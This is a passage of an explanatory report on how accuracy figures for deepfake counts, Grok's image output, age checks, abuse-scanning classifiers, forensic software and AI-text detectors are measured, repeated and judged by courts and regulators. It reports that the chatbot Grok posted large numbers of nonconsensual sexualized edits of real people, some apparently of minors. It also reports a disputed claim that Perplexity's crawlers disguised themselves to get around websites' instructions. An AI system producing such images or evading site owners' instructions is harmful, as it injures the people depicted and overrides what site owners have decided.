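The 98 percent depends just as heavily on where people looked. Home Security Heroes said its material was 95,820 videos, 85 dedicated channels and more than 100 websites connected with deepfakes. Specialist pornography sites are easy to find and count because they exist to display such videos. A fake investment advertisement that runs for a day is much harder to find, and a faked video call leaves nothing online to count.

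Nobody can work out from the sample what share of all deepfake videos is pornographic without knowing what the sample left out. Suppose the 98 percent was right for the videos in the sample, so that about 93,900 of them were pornographic. If there were really 250,000 deepfake videos online and the researchers had missed only non-pornographic ones, the true share would be 38 percent. If they had also missed pornography on private channels, the share would be higher than 38 percent.

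Some sources also misstated these figures when repeating them. Deeptrace had found that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it counted were non-consensual pornography. Spiralytics misreported this as 96 percent of pornographic deepfakes being non-consensual. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) stated that at least 95,820 deepfake videos had "infiltrated the internet" in 2023 alone, but that figure was the total stock, not the number added that year.

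*Deepfake Defences*, by the British regulator Ofcom, relied on Ofcom's own poll. Among adults who said they had seen a deepfake, one in seven had seen a sexual one, according to Biometric Update. That doesn't contradict the 98 percent figure, because the poll measured what people come across and the count measured what certain websites store. People may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they have watched pornography. But the poll is a better guide to the deepfakes that the public sees. Ofcom concluded only that non-consensual intimate content appears to be "one of the most common forms" of deepfakes shared online.

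Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, started from a list of people instead of websites and searched for deepfake pornography of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments across the EU. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjustments for age, prominence and several other factors, women were 33 times more likely than men to be affected.

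Since Shultz states whom the search covered, another team could check the same people. But the audit also has limits, because it includes politicians "associated with" deepfake pornography as well as those shown in it, and because politicians are more exposed than most people. Shultz also found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws aimed at deepfakes, and blames poor enforcement. That may be right, but countries with a worse problem might also be more likely to pass such laws.

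The UN office used the 98 percent figure to support a general call for stronger laws and for penalties on technology companies that fail to act. That case would be just as strong at 60 percent. The exact share would matter more to a government dividing a budget between fighting sexual abuse and fighting fraud, but it should not use this figure, because a count of videos leaves out cloned voices, which criminals use in telephone scams.

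### How many sexualized images did Grok make?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, posted many of the edited images publicly. Several groups tried to measure how many of these images it posted.

Copyleaks, which sells AI detectors, published the first widely quoted rate on 31 December. Its staff browsed the public photo tab of Grok's account for images of seemingly real women that had been altered in a sexual way, with no clear sign that the women had consented. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) reported "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute".

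Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

Two other measurements used different methods. DW reported that Reuters reviewed public requests made to Grok over ten minutes on Friday 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok generated around 3 million sexualized images from 29 December to 9 January, including 23,000 that probably showed minors, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Red Hot Cyber put the average at 190 a minute.

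| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Sexualized images of seemingly real women, no clear consent | about 1 |
| Reuters | 2 January, ten minutes | Requests for bikini images | about 10 |
| Oh | 5–6 January, 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | about 112 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–9 January | Sexualized images | about 190 |

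Part of the hundredfold gap between Copyleaks' and Oh's figures could be real growth, since the trend was only days old when Copyleaks looked. A rising share of sexualized images can explain only a little of the gap. The nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January, with no filter for content, and 53 percent included people in minimal clothing, according to its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Oh found that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. Even if the two definitions were the same, a rise from 53 to 85 percent would multiply the count by only 1.6. The rest of the gap would have to come from Grok making more images overall, or from differences in the counting.

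Copyleaks also counted more narrowly. The trend had started with adult-content creators asking Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves, which Copyleaks' consent rule was meant to exclude. Oh's definition, as Bloomberg reported it, includes no such rule. But the most important difference may be that Oh analyzed a full day of posts, while Copyleaks made what it called a "brief observational review". A person looking through a photo tab by hand could not judge 112 images a minute, and the tab may not have shown every image.

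No published data show exactly how much of the gap each of these causes explains. "One a minute" reasonably described what Copyleaks saw, but it was a very poor estimate of what Grok produced. Copyleaks did call its rate conservative and its review limited.

Copyleaks had a commercial reason to make the problem look big, because its post advertised a new detector for AI-altered images. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) advertised the detector again without giving a new rate. Yet the company's figure was by far the lowest of the four, so a reader who lowered it to allow for the sales pitch would have moved further from the truth. The detector also had little to do with the problem, since everyone knew that the images on Grok's account came from Grok. Victims needed X to stop making the images and to take them down.

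The size of the number did matter for comparing X with other websites. Oh found that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Copyleaks' figure of 60 an hour would have put X somewhat below that average, while Oh's figure put it at about 85 times the average.

Some readers never saw that contrast, because the figures changed as people repeated them. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, compared the two but reported Oh's 6,700 images as the total for 24 hours. That is fewer than five a minute, which makes the gap about fivefold instead of a hundredfold. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* kept the hourly rate but misdated Oh's count to late December, when Copyleaks did its review.

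California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used neither figure when he announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. He cited an analysis in which more than half of 20,000 images from between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, a description that matches the AI Forensics sample. A percentage suits an investigator quite well because it shows what the tool was mostly doing and can be estimated without seeing every image. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) also gives the sample size and dates.

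A lower number would probably not have stopped the investigations. A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal on 5 January, two days before Bloomberg published Oh's count, and he was objecting to childlike images, not to how many there were. Even one image a minute is 1,440 a day. The scandal itself clearly affected policy. X first limited image editing to paying users and later blocked edited images of real people in revealing clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But the victims' accounts and the publicly visible images were probably enough to cause that reaction.

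### Australia's trial of age checks

Australia's Parliament voted in November 2024 to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Between those dates, the government paid for a large trial of age-assurance tools, which check or estimate a user's age. It hired the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company whose business is certifying such tools, to run the trial.

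The company published its final report around the start of September 2025 and concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective. It had an interest in that conclusion, though a less direct one than a vendor testing its own product. The Australian government paid for the trial, so no vendor could withhold the fee over a bad result. But a certifier gets more work if governments require age checks, and it would have less to certify if the technology didn't work.

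For this law, how a tool treats people close to 16 matters far more than its average accuracy. Suppose a tool estimates age from a face, and its estimates are right on average but vary around the true age with a standard deviation of two years. It would misjudge someone who has just turned 10 as 16 or older about once in 700 tries, but someone who has just turned 15 about 31 percent of the time. If the test included many small children and middle-aged adults, the tool's measured overall accuracy could still be excellent.

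The trial can't have caused the ban, because Parliament voted before there were any results, but it could have influenced how the ban works. In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published guidance that didn't prescribe one technology and encouraged platforms to combine several methods. The trial supported that approach, since it had found no single tool that suited every situation. If it had found that face-based estimates were very unreliable near the age limit, eSafety might have pushed platforms toward stricter checks. Ministers would also have faced calls for a delay, though the law required the ban to start within a year.

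### The EU's plan to scan for child abuse material

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging and hosting services to look for child sexual abuse material. Known images are the easiest to find, since software can compare each file with digital fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already identified. Finding new images requires a classifier, and so does spotting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes.

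The Commission set out its evidence in an impact assessment, the document that justifies a proposal and compares the alternatives. For new images, it cited the accuracy of a classifier from Thorn, an American nonprofit that sells detection software to online platforms. At a setting with 99.9 percent precision, the classifier found 80 percent of the abuse images in the test data. For grooming, the Commission relied on Microsoft's reported figure of 88 percent accuracy for its own tool. The Commission said this meant that human reviewers would rule out 12 of every 100 conversations the tool flagged.

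Both are claims about precision, so they depend on the base rate. Suppose half the images in Thorn's test showed abuse. To reach 99.9 percent precision while catching 80 percent of those images, the classifier must have had a false positive rate of about 0.08 percent. On a service where users send a billion pictures a day and one in 100,000 shows abuse, the same classifier would correctly flag 8,000 pictures a day and wrongly flag about 800,000. Its precision would be about 1 percent.

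That example uses invented numbers for the test set and the service. If Thorn measured precision on data where abuse images were as rare as they are in real traffic, the 99.9 percent figure could apply to real traffic too. But without knowing the makeup of the test data, no one can tell how many innocent people's pictures a reviewer would see, which is the number a legislator most needs.

The accuracy claims were directly relevant to the Commission's choice among the options in its impact assessment. One option required services to look only for known images, another added new images, and the broadest, which the Commission chose, also added grooming. EU law allows interference with private communications only if it is proportionate, and an order to scan for new images would be very hard to defend if officials expected most flags to be wrong. The draft law also required detection technology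 to be "sufficiently reliable".

The Commission had other reasons for its choice, above all that a search for known images can't find a child whose abuse is still unreported. It might therefore have proposed the same law even if the figures had been weaker, perhaps with more safeguards. But this is the only one of the five cases in which vendors' figures supported a specific legal power before officials had settled on it, and different figures would have given officials a strong reason to choose a narrower one.

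Other EU institutions were less convinced. In 2023 the European Parliament published a second assessment, which it had commissioned, that cast much more doubt on the accuracy of tools for detecting new images and grooming. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on their own version of the law, without compulsory scanning.

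## How do courts treat vendors' accuracy figures?

Courts rarely decide whether a vendor's accuracy figure is correct, and a whole case can pass without anyone testing it. At the start of a lawsuit, the judge usually assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, including any test results. A party that later wants an expert to rely on the figure at trial has to show that the method behind it is reliable. When a student challenges a university's finding of cheating, the court mainly asks whether the university acted fairly and had a rational basis for its decision.

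### A test quoted in a complaint

In US federal courts, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a lawsuit before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides whether they would plausibly entitle the plaintiff to win. The judge does not assume that unsupported conclusions are true, so citing a published test with a date, a method and a number helps a plaintiff more than calling the defendant dishonest.

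Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and blocks unwanted bots, published a test of this kind in August 2025. It accused the AI search engine Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, to get around websites' instructions to stay away. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and told all bots not to visit them. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers included details from them. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when it reached the instruction. Cloudflare also estimated that a Perplexity crawler posing as an ordinary Chrome browser made 3 to 6 million requests a day.

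Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, a service that runs automated browsers for many customers. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it isn't crawling. A spokesman dismissed the report as a sales pitch. Cloudflare does sell bot-blocking, and a month earlier it had launched a system for charging AI companies to crawl websites.

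The BrowserBase explanation challenges only the count. Perplexity's answers about the unlisted sites are better evidence, because Cloudflare controlled the sites and tested a rival product for comparison. On that point, Cloudflare and Perplexity disagree mostly about whether instructions to bots apply to pages fetched at a user's request.

Several publishers, including Encyclopaedia Britannica, have sued Perplexity for copying their articles. If a publisher's complaint quotes Cloudflare's count, a judge considering a motion to dismiss would assume that the 3 to 6 million requests were Perplexity's. The court would consider Perplexity's figure of 45,000 only at a later stage, when each side can demand the other's records and question the people who did the counting. A judge's decision to let such a case go ahead is therefore no evidence that the count is right.

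### What an expert has to show

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not." Many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh, according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Furman, a federal judge, chairs that committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

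To assess reliability, judges use a list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects:

- the method's known or potential error rate
- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- whether there are standards for how to use it
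- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The Supreme Court set no maximum error rate, and judges can give the factors different weight in different cases. A number from a vendor's website is weak evidence on the first factor if the vendor won't disclose the test set, the threshold or the product version. Even a well-documented rate may have been measured on the wrong kind of material. The Pangram model, for example, wrongly flagged old bilingual web pages far more often than standard test texts. An expert who applied the rate from the standard texts to a bilingual page would have trouble meeting the last condition of Rule 702, even though the original measurement was sound.

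Some state courts, including those of New York and Illinois, use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In that case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure because specialists had not generally accepted it. Under *Frye*, the judge asks whether specialists generally accept the method and does not examine its error rate directly. A new detector with excellent test results might therefore fail because few people have studied it, and an established method might pass despite weak evidence. A vendor can't prove general acceptance with a list of customers, because the test depends on the opinions of people who study how well such tools work.

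### Cybercheck

Cybercheck shows what can happen when lawyers demand the evidence behind an accuracy claim. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, told police that the software could search public online data, connect a suspect with devices and place those devices near a crime scene. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the software was more than 90 percent accurate. Prosecutors used Cybercheck reports in several murder cases, particularly in Akron, Ohio, where juries convicted some of the defendants.

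Defence lawyers, including Donald Malarcik in Akron, asked how the software worked and how anyone had measured its accuracy. According to investigations by NBC News and WIRED in 2024, the company kept its methods secret and did not preserve the data behind its findings, so another expert could not check them. In one Akron case, the company's first report placed the suspect near the scene on a date more than two weeks after the shooting. The company later issued a nearly identical report that gave the date of the shooting. The lawyers also challenged Mosher's statements about his earlier work as an expert witness.

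A New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge excluded a report after Mosher refused to disclose the method, and in other cases prosecutors chose not to use the reports once the defence questioned them. Showing that a tool is right 90 percent of the time requires comparing its answers with known locations, and the company never gave the courts a comparison that others could repeat. The judges' and prosecutors' decisions do not prove that every location Cybercheck reported was wrong.

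The earlier convictions suggest that the legal test works only if somebody uses it. A judge will not normally investigate a figure that the defence doesn't challenge, and many defendants can't afford an expert to do so.

### Access to secret software

Vendors often refuse to reveal how their software works because competitors could copy it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court had to weigh a vendor's interest in secrecy against a defendant's right to challenge the evidence. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixed from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio, which here measures how much more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if he did not. The program had linked the defendant, Corey Pickett, to a handgun and a ski mask that police recovered.

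Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code to prepare for a *Frye* hearing. Cybergenetics, which makes the software, offered an inspection under strict conditions. A reviewer could read the code and take handwritten notes, but would face a heavy financial penalty if the secrets got out. The company also argued that reading the code was pointless, because a reviewer covering ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all of its roughly 170,000 lines. It pointed instead to published studies in which TrueAllele had performed well.

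The court ordered access under a protective order, which lets experts examine material but forbids them to reveal it. The judges reasoned that validation studies can't rule out programming mistakes that show up only in certain cases. They had examples from similar software, including a New York case in which a defence expert obtained the code of another DNA program and found that it discarded some data in a way its developers had not disclosed.

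Under *Pickett*, judges decide case by case whether a defendant gets access to a program. They consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, and whether a protective order can keep the program's secrets safe. Other courts have required less disclosure. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele under *Frye* although the defence had not seen the source code, because it found enough evidence that specialists accepted the program.

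Source code would probably be less useful for checking an AI detector. A classifier's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned from its training examples, so reading the source code reveals little about which essays it will wrongly flag. An opposing expert would learn more from running the same version of the detector on a few thousand texts of known origin that resemble the disputed one. The expert would also need to know what the vendor had trained it on. Testing a commercial detector would require permission to run the tests and disclose the results in court, which some software licences restrict.

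### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party presents a computer's conclusion without an expert. Suppose a police employee runs a face-recognition program without knowing how it works and tells the jury that it found a match. The employee has given no expert opinion, so it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies. The National Law Review warns that results from AI forensic tools can currently reach a jury under the rules on relevance and authenticity "without facing a true reliability hearing".

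Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version that the federal judiciary published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human witness (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on it and received more than 70 written comments.

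Supporters of proposed FRE 707 argued that a party shouldn't be able to avoid the reliability test by presenting AI evidence without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* makes this argument on the ground that AI output often does the same job as expert testimony. Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote to the committee because of the many negative comments, arguing that the rule would help with problems the existing rules can't fully handle. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already presenting AI evidence without experts.

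Many opponents objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. The American Association for Justice (*Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence*, 2026), a trial lawyers' group, also found the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) notes that other critics feared long side disputes over admissibility.

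The critics also disputed that there was a problem. A witness at a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that lawyers would hardly ever offer complex AI output without an expert, because doing so would be risky for their own side. That may be true of a well-funded company in a commercial dispute, but it is less convincing for criminal cases, where a prosecutor may treat a software match as routine police evidence and the defence may lack the money to object.

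Some commenters wanted a stricter rule that would always require an expert. The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft would cover only "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side.

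The note attached to the revised draft contains the most useful official list of questions about a vendor's accuracy figure. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the result
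- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access, for example through a research licence
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works

Cybercheck would have done badly on most of these questions. Turnitin or Pangram would do better on the one about independent evaluation, though the answers would depend on the kind of text in dispute. The note also recommends warning juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, since nobody can cross-examine a machine.

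The draft rule isn't law and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the revised version out for comment until it had consulted technology experts at a meeting in October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether the rule is needed at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

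An Ontario committee has drafted rules for civil cases that cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the committee expected to have the text in November.

### Claims that evidence is a deepfake

Detectors could also enter a trial when one side says the other side's video is fake. Under the current federal rules, the party offering a video only needs evidence that would let a reasonable jury find it genuine. A witness who recognises the people in it may be enough, although a good deepfake would fool that witness.

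The same committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), to deal with this. To trigger an inquiry, a party calling a video a deepfake would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with AI. The side offering the video would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft doesn't mention detectors, but a party could try to use a detector's flag as evidence of fabrication. If judges accepted a flag from any tool, parties could use a detector with many false positives to challenge almost any genuine recording. Judges would do better to ask for the tool's false positive rate on recordings of similar quality.

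Such disputes still seem rare in federal courts. The judiciary's research centre surveyed all federal trial judges, and only 15 of the 931 who responded (1.6 percent) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The true share could be higher or lower, because 55 percent of the judges didn't respond. Of the other respondents, 82 percent said they would want some initial evidence before considering such a challenge. The committee also heard about two rulings with opposite outcomes. A New York appeals court excluded a video that the other side called a deepfake, while a federal court in Virginia decided that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. The committee has left this draft unpublished too, and the Justice Department argues that the existing rules are adequate.

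### Newby v. Adelphi University

Most court decisions involving AI text detectors so far concern students. In these cases the rules on expert evidence hardly matter, because a university's disciplinary panel doesn't have to follow them and the court reviews only the panel's decision.

Orion Newby submitted a history paper on Christianity and Islam in November 2024, during his first semester at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State. Newsday reports that Turnitin rated it 100 percent AI-generated. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him, saying the paper didn't sound like Newby or any college student. Newby, who has learning and neurological disabilities, said he had worked on it with a tutor from a university support program. He ran the paper through two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written.

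The university's academic integrity officer ruled against Newby, then rejected his appeal. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and a second offence could have led to expulsion. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, the violation report gave no details of how Turnitin arrived at its score.

Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions that are arbitrary or unfair. On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber found the university's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. She wrote that the integrity officer had "failed to even consider" the two contrary results, and that the university had denied Newby a meaningful appeal by letting the officer review his own decision. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* explains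 that the ruling relied on the university's promises to its students, including a right to due process in its code of conduct.

Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool". Newsday adds that Turnitin advertises accuracy of 96 percent or higher, depending on the text. The judge didn't have to decide whether either claim was true, because even if Turnitin were very accurate, the university would have acted unfairly by ignoring Newby's evidence. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not use AI. That goes further than the passages Newsday quotes, which concern the university's reasoning and appeal process.

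Newby's lawyer called the result "groundbreaking", and Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) agrees that it was unusual, because American courts have been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions on academic integrity. Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, which most falsely accused students couldn't afford.

### Harris v. Adams

The parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts got the opposite result in 2024. Their son and a classmate had used AI on a history project. The school gave him failing grades on parts of the project and a Saturday detention, and at first kept him out of the National Honor Society. The parents argued that the school's handbook had no rule against using AI in this way. They asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have changed his grade and cleared his record while the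 case went on.

After Turnitin flagged parts of the script, the teacher checked the document's revision history and found that the student had spent about 52 minutes in it, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. He had pasted in large blocks of text. The script also cited books that don't exist, a common chatbot mistake.

In November 2024 Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson refused the injunction because the parents were unlikely to win. He found that school officials could reasonably conclude that the student had broken the academic honesty rules, which forbade passing off other work as one's own, even if the rules didn't mention AI. The detector's accuracy made little difference because the family did not deny that he had used AI and argued only that the rules allowed it. The case suggests that a detector's flag can be a useful reason to look further, but it doesn't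 show how a court would treat a flag without other evidence.

### Haishan Yang and the University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang was a third-year doctoral student in health economics when he took a written exam in August 2024. The instructions allowed course materials but no AI tools. All four graders suspected he had used one, and in November a disciplinary panel voted five to zero to expel him. Yang denies using AI and has challenged the decision in several courts.

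Accounts of the detector's role differ. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025) claims that the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero, but Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Yang complained that the panel had admitted an AI-probability score over his objection, so the panel could have received the score but based its decision on other evidence. It cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, inconsistencies in Yang's testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing.

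Some of this other evidence has no known error rate either. One faculty member put the exam questions into an AI program and found the output similar to Yang's answers. That similarity is hard to interpret without also comparing the output with answers from students who didn't use AI, because correct answers to a technical question tend to resemble each other. Nobody appears to have measured the graders' false positive rate in spotting AI writing, either. The remaining evidence doesn't become more reliable when a court disregards GPTZero's score.

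The university could also point to an earlier incident. TechSpot reported that Yang had once submitted homework that still contained an instruction to rewrite the text "like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and he received a warning.

A federal judge dismissed Yang's suit against university employees on 31 October 2025. The court found that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. It also considered his procedural claims premature because he hadn't yet used all the remedies available under Minnesota law. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* reports a dismissal without prejudice, meaning that Yang could sue again, but the Mealey's article *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports one with prejudice.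 They may be describing different claims, since the Mealey's article refers only to the claim that the expulsion itself was irrational or improperly motivated.

On 2 February 2026, five days after the Newby ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals also ruled against Yang. The court mainly considered whether "substantial evidence" supported the panel's finding, and decided that it did. Under that standard, judges assess whether the panel had enough evidence to reach its conclusion, without deciding for themselves whether the student used AI.

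Yang had also complained that staff broke privacy law by giving his exam answers to ChatGPT and an AI detector. McKenzie (2025) dismissed that complaint in *Order of Dismissal*, noting that Yang had cited no rule against using AI software to investigate cheating and that the answers in his exhibits contained nothing that identified him. The administrative law judge had no power to review the expulsion.

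### Why the detector's accuracy stays undecided

Newby won and Yang lost mainly because of how their universities treated them. Adelphi ignored Newby's evidence and gave him no independent appeal, while Minnesota gave Yang a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* reaches a similar conclusion and points out that no court has declared detectors junk. No court in these cases endorsed a detector's accuracy figure either.

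A university may also reverse its decision before a court assesses the detection software. In India, law student Kaustubh Shakkarwar sued O.P. Jindal Global University after it failed him over exam answers that its software had rated 88 percent AI-generated. The university then passed him, and in November 2024 the Punjab and Haryana High Court closed the case without ruling on the software.

The rulings in these discipline cases are not evidence of how often a detector is wrong. Vendors can truthfully say that courts have upheld discipline in cases where somebody used a detector, and critics that a court threw out a finding based on one.

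### An average error rate and one student

Even if a detector's error rate is correct, a disciplinary panel can't use it alone to work out how likely a flagged student is to be innocent. As explained earlier, that chance also depends on the base rate and on the other evidence about the student. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from a false positive rate of 1 percent that a flagged student has only a 1 percent chance of being innocent.

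Results like those Adelphi ignored can greatly reduce the probability that an essay is AI-written. Suppose that 10 percent of the essays in a class are AI-written and that a detector flags 85 percent of AI essays and 1 percent of human ones. By Bayes' rule, a flagged essay has about a 90 percent chance of being AI-written. If two other detectors with the same error rates both classify the essay as human, and all three make their mistakes independently, that chance falls to about 18 percent.

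These numbers are invented, and the real effect would depend on the quality of the other detectors. If they missed 60 percent of AI essays instead of 15, the chance would fall only to about 78 percent. A student might also try ten detectors and report the two most favourable results. So a panel shouldn't simply count detectors for and against, but it has no good reason to consider only the one its university pays for.

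Panels can also count the same evidence twice. A professor may suspect an essay because the prose is smoother than the student's usual writing, then run a detector that reacts to the same smoothness. The flag seems to confirm the professor's suspicion, but a tutor's corrections could explain both the suspicion and the flag. Newby had worked with a tutor on his paper, though the published accounts don't show whether this affected Turnitin's score.

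Evidence about how the student wrote the work avoids much of this problem. Drafts, notes, revision histories and a conversation about the sources can all count for or against the student. In the Hingham case, a document history showing eight hours of gradual typing and rewriting would have been strong evidence for the student, whatever Turnitin's average error rate was.

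## What proof must a company hold before it advertises an accuracy figure?

A US company that advertises an accuracy figure must already hold good evidence for it, which lawyers call substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against a company that doesn't, without having to prove that the figure is wrong.

The rule comes from a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC reasoned that people who read a factual claim in an advertisement assume the seller has a reasonable basis for making it. If the seller has none, the advertisement misleads them, even if the claim later turns out to be true. For example, if a company advertises in March that its detector is 98 percent accurate but first tests it in June, a result of 98 percent wouldn't excuse the March advertisement.

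Only objective claims need this support. A seller may call its detector "amazing" without proof, because nobody can measure that. The FTC decides how much evidence a measurable claim needs by considering factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of a proper test and what experts in the field would expect. A seller that cites evidence must have at least the evidence it cites, so "independent tests show 98 percent accuracy" requires independent tests.

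In recent settlements over AI products, the FTC has demanded "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other work that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. How this standard applies to AI is still unsettled. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects companies to need information about both the training and the testing of a model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

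### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold tools for writing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector highlighted sentences that sounded machine-made so that customers could rewrite them. Anyone could use it for free, within limits. From September 2023 to August 2024, the company also offered unlimited use for $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised until June 2024 that its detector was 98 percent accurate, or more exactly 98.3 percent, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other AI. It told customers that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. On one web page, it presented false positives as a strength and said the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

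Workado's detector was a free model that two undergraduates at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had built for their thesis, and Workado did no training of its own. Sivesind and Winje explain in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that they trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The model was 98.2 percent accurate on other abstracts of the same kind. The FTC alleged that Workado based its advertised figure on the students' results for academic text, and never tested the detector on marketing copy or on text from the other AI programs it named.

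### Who measured the 53 percent

In its April 2025 press release announcing the case, the FTC contrasted Workado's claim with "independent testing" that had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content. Crowell & Moring repeated this to clients, but the complaint describes something different.

The two students who tested the model were independent of Workado, but they had also built it. The 53.2 percent is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model caught, not its accuracy, and it makes the false negative rate 46.8 percent. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI non-academic texts was 74.5 percent. Even at that accuracy, it made about 15 times as many errors as Workado's advertised figure implied.

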